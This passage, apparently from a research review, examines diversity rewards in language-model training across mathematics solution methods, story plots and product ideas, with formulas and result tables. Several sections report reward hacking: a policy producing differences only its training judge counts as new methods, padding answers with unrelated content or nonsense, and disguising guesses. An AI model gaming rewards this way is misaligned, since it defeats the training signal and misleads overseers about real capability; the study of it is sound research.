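The second row of the table fits this account. The policy's outputs were still fairly ordinary in the opening rounds. It then earned its reward with one early jump into nonsense, far from those first outputs, and showed no clear sign of moving further.

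This also helps explain why nonsense raised the distance from the start of the conversation for the trained model but lowered it at a sampling temperature of 2.0. At that temperature, the text is incoherent from the first round, so later nonsense resembles the opening. The trained model began with readable text, so its later nonsense differed from the opening. The score can therefore rise or fall when a conversation breaks down, depending on how it began.

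The loss function includes a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the original model, but the penalty may have had very little effect. As published, it adds $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each sampled token. The second term doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so it drops out of the gradient. If the code follows the formula, the original model's probabilities never influenced training, and training did not constrain the quality or plausibility of the policy's outputs. Kong and colleagues conclude only that this reward was insufficient and that other designs might work. The experiment tests a distance reward without safeguards, and is a much weaker test of methods such as DQO or MoDA.

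Kong and colleagues also tried to steer a model away from repetition without training it. At each token, a modified sampler for Llama-3-8B-Instruct penalized candidates that would make the reply resemble recent messages, as measured partly by the model's internal states and partly by a small embedding model. Vocabulary grew faster than under ordinary sampling, but content did not become more varied according to the different embedding model they used for all their measurements. The average distance from the opening rounds was 0.110, compared with 0.144 under ordinary sampling, a difference that could be due to chance. The distance between runs halved from 0.214 to 0.108.

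### Counting only valid outputs

A common remedy is to compute diversity only over outputs that pass a check. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, do this when training a model to rewrite worked solutions to mathematics problems. Fine-tuning a model on solutions from elsewhere can make it worse at other tasks, and the rewrites are meant to reduce this damage by staying closer to that model's own way of writing.

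The policy produces ten rewrites of each solution. A rewrite is valid if a program finds the final answer correct and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, finds the reasoning sound. Invalid rewrites get no reward. The method also excludes them when it measures distances between the valid ones, because a valid rewrite could otherwise earn reward just for being different from an invalid one.

Within the valid set $S^+$, let $D$ be the average distance between pairs. Each rewrite $k$ earns what it adds to that average:

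$$d_k = \max\left(0,\; D(S^+) - D(S^+_{-k})\right)$$

Suppose two valid rewrites are identical and a third is at distance 0.4 from both. The average pairwise distance is 0.27. Removing the third rewrite would lower the average to 0, so it gets a reward of 0.27. Removing one of the duplicates would raise the average to 0.4, so neither duplicate gets a reward.

This rule also rewards splitting into two clusters much less than plain average distance does. If ten valid rewrites split evenly into two tight clusters, removing any one leaves the average distance unchanged, so none earns a bonus. A rewrite of a third kind, equally far from both clusters, would earn a bonus.

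Wang and colleagues compared this strict rule with a softer version that also gave the bonuses to invalid rewrites. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 75.0% of rewrites were valid under the strict rule and 71.6% under the softer one. Models trained on the strict rule's rewrites averaged 21.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.5% for the softer rule's. Besides the diversity bonus, the softer version gave invalid rewrites a bonus for text to which the original model assigns high probability, so the difference doesn't come from diversity alone.

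Removing only the diversity bonus lowered the mathematics average to 20.2% and the average on general benchmarks from 43.2% to 40.9%, but slightly raised the share of valid rewrites, to 75.3%. The bonus therefore seems to have made the rewrites more useful as training data while barely reducing the share that were valid, although these benchmarks don't measure whether the rewrites differed in method or only in presentation.

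How much a validity check prevents depends on what it covers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives its diversity bonus only to correct solutions and caps its size. The response about Gretchen's coins would pass that check, because its answer was correct and the unrelated problem came after it. The cap would limit the model's reward for adding the problem but not remove it. A judge that reads the whole text might penalize the second problem, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their judge's verdicts on reasoning against human ones.

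An open conversation has no correct answer, so the check would have to assess coherence. That would probably have excluded most of the "next step" transcripts but not fluent paraphrases.

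## Different solution methods in mathematics

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so researchers can set wrong answers aside and examine how much the correct solutions differ. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prints six correct solutions that one model wrote to the same problem. In a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, the bisector of angle C meets AB at D, and the task is to find the length of CD. All six solutions start by showing that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then use a standard formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. The four that use the formula still differ in their headings, numbering and variable names.

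### DIVER's rewards for text and equations

DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, adds a diversity bonus to GRPO. The policy writes $G = 8$ solutions to each problem. One version of the bonus measures how little the text of solution $o_i$ overlaps with the text of the others:

$$\text{TD}(o_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(1 - \text{BLEU}(o_i, o_j)\right)$$

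The other version measures the share of a solution's equations that appear in no other solution:

$$\text{ED}(o_i) = \frac{\left|F(o_i) \setminus \bigcup_{j \neq i} F(o_j)\right|}{|F(o_i)|}$$

where $F(o_i)$ is the set of equations in solution $i$. A program finds the equations by their typesetting marks. In a check on five responses, it found 87 of 95.

Equations seem to reflect the solution method more closely than words do, but they can also differ between solutions that use the same method. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. Two solutions can both use the quadratic formula, but if one writes out $\sqrt{25-24}$ and the other goes straight to $(5 \pm 1)/2$, each contains an equation that the other lacks. Factoring into $(x-2)(x-3)$ would be a different method.

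DIVER has two main safeguards against reward hacking. Only correct solutions get the bonus, and a cap limits its size:

$$r'_i = r_i + \lambda \cdot \min(d_i,\, 0.65) \quad \text{if solution } i \text{ is correct}$$

Here $d_i$ is the text or equation score. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training, so the bonus is never more than 0.065, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

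DIVER's experiments show that the first safeguard matters. When the bonus went to all solutions, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy dropped sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor.

The cap limits the bonus's influence less than its size suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences. When the policy always solves a problem, the bonus therefore provides the whole training signal, however small $\lambda$ is.

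The paper also offers a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof splits the bonus into changes in diversity, one per token, that add up to the diversity of the finished solution. In a task that ends, the guarantee holds only if this total is the same for every solution. The total varies between solutions in DIVER, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and two equally correct solutions with different wording earn different rewards.

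On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DIVER averaged 42.3% across six mathematics benchmarks with the text bonus, 43.0% with the equation bonus and 43.1% with both. A GRPO variant with a looser limit on increases in token probability reached 40.7%, and the best of the other exploration methods reached 41.8%. With 32 tries per problem, DIVER found a correct answer 70.5% of the time, compared with at most 67.7% for the others. Its largest lead at 32 tries was 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30, on AIME 2025.

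The DIVER paper compares four trained models on its text and equation scores and on two similarity measures based on embeddings and a model's internal states, to show that the scores capture more than surface variation. All four measures ranked the models in the same order, but none measures solution methods, and all could be affected by wording. The GRPO variant was more diverse than DIVER on every measure but less accurate, so greater measured diversity can't by itself explain DIVER's gains.

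### Human labels for solution methods

To find out whether such rewards lead to more methods, one first has to define a method. Lee and colleagues study approach-level diversity, the variety of strategies among correct solutions to one problem. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
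- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as using coordinates or reasoning from the figure alone

The test set contains 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. About half the pairs use the same approach and half use different ones. Two of 17 annotators labeled each pair, and all 17 had at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field. The two annotators agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so the definition is easier to apply in intermediate algebra than in the other two areas.

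Lee and colleagues then compared the labels with two common distances, one based on shared word pairs and one based on embeddings. By both measures, two versions of the same method were sometimes further apart than two different methods, partly because correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their method, such as the division of AB into 5 and 4 in the triangle problem. Both distances distinguished methods much less well on problems where solutions shared more of their words.

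The other reason is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the method, for instance by turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. These small changes pushed pairs with the same method further apart than the original pairs with different methods. Also changing the overall presentation, such as from wordy to compact, added little to the effect.

### A judge that groups solutions by method

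For larger experiments, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to group correct solutions by approach. With early prompts, it separated solutions because of differences in notation or extra checking steps, so they instructed it in the final prompt to merge groups when in doubt. Its classifications matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs.

That figure combines clear and disputed cases, on which the judge's results were very different. On the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed, the judge disagreed with them on only two. It must therefore have differed from the final labels on ten of the other 16, where the annotators disagreed and Lee and colleagues settled the label themselves. The judge is reliable when people agree, but there is no firm standard for evaluating it on close cases.

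Many math problems have few distinct solution methods. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that a small model, Qwen3-4B, could carry out successfully. About 33% of the competition problems in MATH passed this filter, compared with 49% in the harder OlympiadBench and 0.7% in GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems. Tests on GSM8K can therefore show very little about how varied a model's methods are.

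Lee and colleagues checked five diversity scores on sets of four solutions, using the judge's groups as the standard. The scores were based on word pairs, self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and distances between the separate steps of each solution. A score passed if it rated the set with more approaches as more diverse. All five did well at comparing sets with one and two approaches, but much worse at comparing two with three or three with four.

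This pattern held for solutions from three base models, problems from OlympiadBench and several embedding models. When Lee and colleagues compared individual pairs of solutions, even the step-by-step score, which uses a language model to break solutions into steps, was no better than counting shared word pairs.

### Approach coverage after training

Approach coverage, or Cov@16, is the expected number of different methods among 16 correct solutions to one problem. Lee and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and sorted the correct ones into groups. If there are $M$ correct solutions and group $i$ contains $n_i$ of them, then

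$$\text{Cov@}16 = \sum_i \left(1 - \binom{M - n_i}{16} \Big/ \binom{M}{16}\right)$$

Each term is the chance that a random draw of 16 solutions includes at least one from that group, so a method the model rarely uses adds little to coverage. For example, if all 64 solutions are correct and are divided between two methods, an even split gives a coverage of 2.00, a split of 60 to 4 gives 1.69, and a split of 63 to 1 gives 1.25.

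Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of two sizes on MATH for 100 steps. They tested DIVER's two bonuses and DQO, the reward based on embedding volume, and measured pass@32 on OlympiadBench.

| Training | 3B Cov@16 | 3B pass@32 | 7B Cov@16 | 7B pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 60.30 | 1.956 | 66.52 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 64.44 | 1.761 | 71.70 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 63.85 | 1.508 | 66.20 |
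| DIVER, text | 1.519 | 65.93 | 1.524 | 72.19 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 66.67 | 1.573 | 71.11 |

Every trained model used fewer methods than its base model. On the 7B model, all three diversity rewards gave lower coverage than plain GRPO. On the 3B model, DQO and the equation bonus gave slightly higher coverage than GRPO and the text bonus gave much lower coverage, but these differences did not hold up in further checks. Lee and colleagues repeated the 3B training with three random seeds and also scored the original 3B models with a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

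| Training (3B) | Cov@16, average of three runs | Cov@16, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 (no training runs) | 2.129 |
| GRPO | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.791 |
| DQO | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.766 |
| DIVER, text | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.756 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 1.712 |

The ranking among the trained 3B models is mostly noise. The text bonus is far behind in the first table but close to GRPO when scored by the second judge. The loss relative to the base model is much larger than the variation between runs, and no diversity reward clearly prevented it. The 7B results are less certain because they come from one run per method, but the diversity rewards fell short of GRPO by more than the usual variation between the 3B runs.

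Lee and colleagues counted methods only on fairly easy problems, those for which every 3B model produced at least 16 correct solutions out of 64. The results might be different on problems that a model rarely solves.

Pass@32 rose in seven of the eight training runs in the first table, while coverage fell in all eight. The two scores come from different problems, but these results would be compatible even on the same problems, because a model can solve more problems by carrying out its most common method more reliably. Darling's gains at 128 tries could have the same cause, but Lee and colleagues did not test Darling.

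*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) presents a method that stores correct solutions and trains on them again later. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this raised the share of problems solved within 32 tries from 76.7% to 85.0%. But the program checked only final answers and treated all correct solutions to a problem as the same, so training could not balance different derivations.

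*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the solution methods used by Qwen3-14B-Base and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, using 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, but some of them did not appear in the base model's responses. That doesn't prove they were new, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

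*DyJR* (2026) used a judge model to group responses to 50 problems by method and found more methods after its own replay-based training than after GRPO. The counts include methods from wrong attempts, so they aren't comparable to Cov@16.

Leading models also use fewer methods than people do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found 217 strategies in human solutions to 80 competition problems. Gemini recovered 150 of them, GPT 130, DeepSeek 128 and Claude 100. Gemini also used 34 strategies not found in the human solutions. The comparison favors the humans somewhat, since their solutions come from many people.

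### Variety within one method

DIVER's text score rose during part of training even though the number of methods did not. To find out where the increase came from, Lee and colleagues split the score into pairs of solutions with the same method and pairs with different methods:

$$\text{TD} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{different}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that use the same method, and each $\mu$ is the average text distance for that kind of pair. The score can rise when either average grows or when more of the pairs use different methods. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the rise came from greater distances between solutions that used the same method.

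This percentage partly reflects how common same-method pairs are. If 80% of pairs use the same method and all pairs move apart by the same amount, same-method pairs account for 80% of the rise. The percentage therefore isn't evidence that DIVER rewords same-method solutions more than others, though it does show that most of the improvement in the score required no new method.

Lee and colleagues compared equation diversity in sets of four solutions that all used one method and in sets split evenly between two methods. It rose sharply in the single-method sets and stayed about the same in the two-method sets, so the policy had come to write out the algebra of a single method in more ways.

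### Paying a judge model's verdict

If wording and equations are poor substitutes for methods, one could reward variety in methods directly. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3B model. During training, a Qwen3.5 judge with 35 billion parameters grouped the correct solutions to each problem by method, and each solution received a bonus that was smaller for larger groups.

They tried three formulas. The first gives each correct solution a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of correct solutions in its group. Eight correct solutions receive a total of 2.83 if they are all in one group, 3.65 if they split seven and one, and 4 if they split evenly into two groups, so the bonus favors balance. The second formula, $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$, is a smoothed version that is less sensitive to small differences in group size. The third gives each solution $1/n$, so every group's total is 1 regardless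 of its size.

After training, Lee and colleagues measured coverage both with the judge that had supplied the reward and with GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

| Training (3B) | Cov@16, GPT-5.2 | Cov@16, training judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Judge reward, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Judge reward, smoothed | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Judge reward, $1/n$ | 1.492 | 1.708 |

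Policies trained with each of the three rewards for using more methods ended up with fewer methods than plain GRPO by GPT-5.2's count, and about as many by the training judge's count. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ reward, coverage fell 38% during training by GPT-5.2's count and 18% by the training judge's.

GPT-5.2 found more methods than the Qwen judge did in solutions from the base model. Ordinary GRPO training narrowed this gap, while training on the Qwen judge's verdicts reversed it in every model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counts as separate methods.

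This is reward hacking, but it was not very successful. Even by the training judge's count, coverage ended well below the base model's and barely above GRPO's. Accuracy on one try was 29.4% to 29.7%, compared with 27.8% for GRPO, so someone who tracked only accuracy and the training judge's count would have had no reason to suspect the reward.

The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter policy and one training judge, and each formula seems to have had only one run. The results of all three runs are consistent, though, and their coverage is lower than one would expect from the variation between GRPO runs. A stronger judge might be harder to exploit, but it would take more compute to run on every group of solutions.

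A judge could also work from summaries, which hide much of the wording that a policy might exploit. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) uses summaries this way for evaluation. One model call describes the method of each solution in a sentence or two, leaving out notation, arithmetic and style, and a second call groups the descriptions. When GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 grouped the same descriptions, their agreement averaged 0.72 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance. That is good agreement for measurement, but it does not show how reliable the groups would remain if they were used as a training reward.

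### Scoring a whole set of answers

The rewards so far score each solution separately, although the score depends on the other solutions. An alternative is to score a set of solutions and give every member the same credit. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed multiplying a set's average reward by its diversity:

$$f(x, y_1, \dots, y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x, y_i)\right) \cdot d(x, y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

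A set scores well only if it is both successful and varied. A proof for a simplified setting also shows that once a successful action becomes likely enough, the objective stops concentrating more probability on it alone.

Tests of the objective used grid worlds, where an agent moves through rooms to carry out instructions such as picking up a ball. Two routes counted as different if they passed through different sets of rooms. A program can check this exactly, so the policy can't increase its measured diversity by rewording the same route.

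The method had a clearly higher success rate than the standard alternatives on three of the five tasks and about matched the best of them on the other two. On the pickup task, it succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative and 33.4% for PPO. It also solved more layouts when given many attempts at each.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models and mathematics. A judge model groups eight solutions to a problem by strategy. The eight solutions form 70 possible sets of four, and $d$ is the number of strategies in a set divided by the size of the set. The advantage of a solution is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all 70 sets.

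Suppose seven of the eight solutions are correct and use the same method. The effect of training then depends on the eighth.

| Eighth response | Its advantage | Advantage of each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, different method | +0.125 | −0.018 |
| Wrong, different method | +0.063 | −0.009 |
| Wrong, gibberish or a bare guess | −0.031 | +0.004 |

In the second case, training makes a wrong solution more likely and the correct ones slightly less likely. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a promising method may fail at first and need practice. DIVER reports that rewarding wrong solutions for diversity ruined training, but its bonus went to a wrong solution regardless of how the others scored. In Poly-EPO, a set in which every solution is wrong scores zero, so a wrong solution gains only if others in its sets are correct.

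The last row of the table depends on the judge. Orney and colleagues noticed that policies sometimes guessed the answer without any steps or wrote unintelligible text, so they told the judge to put such responses in a special group that doesn't count toward diversity. A policy that makes a guess look like an unusual argument would move from the third row to the second.

Hu and colleagues treat wrong solutions in the opposite way. They also have a judge group solutions by strategy, but they multiply each solution's GRPO advantage by $1/f^{\,a}$, where $f$ is the size of its group and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. A correct solution keeps its full positive advantage if its method is rare and has it reduced if its method is common. Wrong solutions have negative advantages, so the same weight penalizes mistakes in rare methods more than mistakes in common ones. This could discourage a new method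 before the policy has learned to use it.

Both methods improved results when the model was allowed many tries. Hu and colleagues averaged pass@k over every number of tries k up to 256. On AIME, their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.335, compared with 0.302 before training and 0.273 after ordinary reinforcement learning. On mathematics questions from the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 0.291, the same as before training. They also report that their model covers more of the strategies that human annotators identified.

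Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Poly-EPO and found pass@k gains of up to 20% on mathematics test sets. GRPO fell behind the untrained model with as few as 32 tries, and so did a version of GRPO with an ordinary bonus for rare strategies. That version used the same judge as Poly-EPO, so Poly-EPO's advantage seems to come from how its objective combines diversity with correctness.

The evidence that Poly-EPO increases the number of methods is weaker. During training, the number of strategies among correct solutions rose steadily under Poly-EPO, while under GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct both supplied the reward and counted the strategies. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the count was misleading when the training judge also did the counting. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could exploit their judge.

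They also found that solutions from the Poly-EPO model diverge from each other at an earlier token than solutions from the GRPO model do. This may reflect an early choice of method, but two solutions also diverge at the first token if one begins with "Let" and the other with "First", even if they use the same method.

In a separate test, models had to find a pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as $y = x^2 + 3x + 7$, and each different pair counted as a different strategy. Poly-EPO produced many more correct pairs than GRPO. However, a model can produce any number of pairs with the same method, by choosing a new $x$ each time and calculating $y$, so this test doesn't show that the methods varied.

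### When different methods help

Using different methods helps someone who samples several solutions if it makes the solutions less likely to all fail together. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with one method and 10% of the time with another, but nobody knows which is which. Picking one method at random and using it for all four tries gives at least one success 67% of the time. Using each method for two tries gives at least one success 99% of the time, although the average success rate per try is 50% either way.

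Lee and colleagues tested this by telling models which methods to use. For each problem, GPT-5.2 wrote several methods that a small model could carry out. The researchers then compared 16 solutions that all used one method with 16 solutions divided among four methods. The table shows majority-vote accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

| Model | Vote, one method | Vote, four methods | Pass@16, one method | Pass@16, four methods |
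|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 | 64.9 | 81.7 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with its own list of methods | 67.4 | 69.8 | 84.6 | 86.7 |

Four methods were better in every row. The last row is closest to ordinary use because no stronger model suggests methods, and its gains are less than half those in the row above.

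The model must also be able to carry out the methods. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in a single response. One learned from examples with three different methods, and the other from examples that presented one method in three formats. On OlympiadBench, the methods version's three solutions had an average accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 55.5% for the formats version. When asked for one ordinary solution, the two were about equally accurate, at 69.0% and 68.3%. Part of the difference may therefore reflect difficulty writing one solution in three formats, rather than a benefit from varied methods.

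On problems where the original Qwen3-4B could carry out the alternative methods, the methods version led by 11.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also found 30 problems with alternative methods that a stronger model could carry out but Qwen3-4B could not. The lead on those 30 problems was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

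## Story plots, ideas and viewpoints

Stories, product ideas and opinions have no final answer that a program can check. To compare their content, researchers label features larger than a sentence, such as the events of a plot or the position an answer takes. In stories, these features include the emotional arc (the rise and fall of feeling) and the type of opening, such as dialogue or a description of a place.

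*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, examined emotional arcs and openings in creative writing by models whose post-training was designed to preserve diversity. The variety of both still collapsed. Researchers had mostly judged such training by wording and embedding distance, which don't directly measure arcs or openings. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward.

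A small hidden preference in a reward model can have a large effect on plots. Suppose the reward model scores stories with hopeful endings 0.2 higher than other stories. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a hopeful ending by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7. A model that started with half its endings hopeful would write 88% of them that way. A bonus for embedding distance may do little to prevent this, because a hopeful story about a ship and a hopeful story about a bakery already have distant embeddings.

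*Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed fiction through successive stages of post-training and reported less variation in theme, emotion and style. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured diversity as the entropy of the stories' content labels. Instruction-tuned models scored far below base models, and larger ones generally scored below smaller ones. The gap between tuned and base models remained substantial when the tuned models brainstormed first or were told to write several varied stories together.

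A model could change some of these labels without changing the plot. *Beyond Surface Alignment* scores each sentence of a story for arousal, or emotional intensity, and compares the smoothed curves of these scores across stories. More excited wording could change the curve even if the events stayed the same. The paper also compares the relative positions of turning points. If a turning point comes after 300 words of a 1,000-word story, adding 500 words of scenery at the start moves it from 30% to 53% of the way through.

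### Learning more from unusual stories

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, report more encouraging results. Their data come from a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. They trained models on pairs of stories, one with more votes than the other, and gave more weight to pairs whose winning story was unusual. The DPO version of their loss is

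$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_w \log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning story, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The weight $\delta_w$ is new and is based on the winning story's average embedding distance from the other stories for that prompt. Chung and colleagues rescale the weights so that the lowest is 0 and the average is 1.

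Suppose three of four stories are about a nervous new king and are 0.2 apart from each other, while the fourth, about a bear prince, is 0.8 from each of them. Each king story's average distance from the other stories is 0.4, and the bear story's is 0.8. After rescaling, the weights are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so pairs in which a king story is preferred have no effect on training. This may be why quality dropped when Chung and colleagues limited the data to four stories per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to the level of ordinary DPO but lost some of the added diversity.

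They measured distance with two embedding models, one for meaning and one for style. The style model captures whether the same person seems to have written two texts. Weighting by meaning raised semantic diversity, weighting by style raised stylistic diversity, and combining the two raised both. The best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, came close to the human stories in semantic diversity and fell slightly short in stylistic diversity. However, the weights and the diversity scores came from the same two embedding models, so the scores may overstate the gains.

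A human evaluation gives more direct evidence about content, because the evaluators read summaries, which remove most differences in style. The evaluators were five of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written each set. They judged the new model's sets more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison. Most of that advantage may come from training on varied human stories, since ordinary DPO on the same data also scored above GPT-4o on diversity. In comparisons with ordinary DPO, the evaluators chose the new model's set 62% of the time and the DPO model's 26%. The evidence that the weighting itself increases diversity is weaker, because the evaluators' agreement on these choices was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

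The examples do show new content. One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote three stories about a new king's self-doubt and one about a newly promoted manager's. The new model wrote about a president who cannot take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and the bear prince. But two of these summaries mention no ruler, so some of the variety may come from ignoring the prompt.

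These results don't contradict the workshop paper. Chung and colleagues didn't label emotional arcs or openings, and four stories about different people could still begin the same way and follow the same arc.

### Counting repeated plot elements

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) measure plot repetition in *Echoes in AI*. In their main example, GPT-4 continued a short story by Franz Kafka 100 times. The narrator, lost on the way to the station, asks a policeman for directions. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. A bakery serves as a landmark in 16 of the continuations.

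Their score, called Sui Generis, estimates how unusual each segment of a story is. The model receives the first $j$ segments and writes $K = 20$ alternative continuations. GPT-4 then judges whether each continuation contains a plot element like segment $i$, ignoring names, specific objects and dates. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share that do, the score is

$$SG_i = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}$$

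With $\lambda = 0.9$, echoes count more when the model has been given less of the story. For example, a policeman who gives directions is more predictable if the model already writes him that way from the first sentence alone.

Changing names or wording has little effect on this score. Xu and colleagues had another model paraphrase ten human stories, and the average score fell by only 4%. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's similarity judgments correlated at 0.85 with human judgments, compared with 0.50 for embeddings and 0.33 for self-BLEU.

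Human stories scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3, but the comparison is uneven because Xu and colleagues check every story against continuations by a model. A high score for a human story means that the model rarely writes that plot, though other people might write it often. Stories by Llama 3 still scored low when GPT-4 wrote the alternative continuations, which partly addresses this problem by showing that the two models share many plot elements. Measuring how much human writers repeat one another would require many human continuations of the same opening.

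The score can also mislead when someone optimizes it. Xu and colleagues built one story piece by piece, sampling 100 candidates at each step and keeping the one with the highest score. The story reached the human level when scored with 20 continuations, but with 100 continuations it scored 3.8, compared with 10.2 for the human story on the same prompt.

Small samples make this likely. If a plot element appears in 2% of a model's continuations, there is a 67% chance that it appears in none of 20, but only a 13% chance that it appears in none of 100. Choosing the best of 100 candidates therefore favors elements that the sample missed by chance. A larger sample reduces the problem but requires more model calls. Even with 20 continuations, scoring an average ten-segment story takes 910 calls, which makes the score impractical as an ordinary training reward.

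### Comparing plots without names

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, compare the structure of whole stories. They ask a judge model to represent each story as a graph, with characters, places, objects and events as nodes and the relations between them as edges. The judge replaces names with labels such as "Character1", so renaming the hero should make no difference. It then estimates how many additions, deletions and relabelings would turn one graph into the other, and divides by the size of the larger graph:

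$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\max(|G_A|, |G_B|)}$$

where $|G|$ is the number of nodes and edges.

This distance and embedding-based measures can give sharply different results. Sahu and colleagues generated training stories by switching between a base model and its post-trained version, using the base model mainly for high-entropy tokens. They then fine-tuned post-trained models on 12,000 of these stories, with or without markers around the passages from the base model. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, with coherence rated from 1 to 5.

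| Version | Embedding distance | Structural distance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.253 | 0.466 | 4.45 |
| Fine-tuned without markers | 0.391 | 0.376 | 3.74 |
| Fine-tuned with markers | 0.301 | 0.478 | 4.36 |

Without the markers, embedding distance rose by more than half while plots became more alike and less coherent. With the markers, structural distance barely changed on this model. The method worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, where structural distance rose from 0.366 to 0.545 and embedding distance from 0.309 to 0.458. But relevance ratings for the stories fell from 3.99 to 3.39, so drift from the prompt may again explain part of the gain.

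Padding can still increase the distance between stories after names are removed. Suppose two stories have the same plot, each with a total of 20 nodes and edges, so their distance is 0. If one gains an irrelevant subplot that adds ten more, the distance becomes 10/30, or 0.33, close to the original Llama model's average of 0.37 between stories. A reward for structural distance could therefore encourage unnecessary events, just as rewards based on wording encouraged comments after a mathematical answer.

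*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) seeks variety from a different source, continuing a base model's pre-training on creative writing. Its method, DivLM, then applies part of the resulting change in weights, so that the model can still follow instructions, before reinforcement learning.

### Product ideas from people and models

Deng and colleagues avoid embeddings as their main measure of diversity because people phrase the same idea in many ways, while a model may describe different ideas in the same terms. Two human suggestions to eat more fruit had a cosine similarity of 0.37, while two different model ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71. Embeddings exaggerated the difference in diversity between people and the model by a factor of two to three, measured in standard deviations.

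They therefore use the same labels as in their temperature test: fitness goal, psychological need and product type. For the main comparison, 99 people each wrote ten ideas, one at a time, and GPT-4o did the same in 99 sessions. In two further conditions, they gave GPT-4o a persona to write from in each session. The "creative" personas were fitness entrepreneurs, while the "ordinary" ones were drawn at random from a large collection and included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

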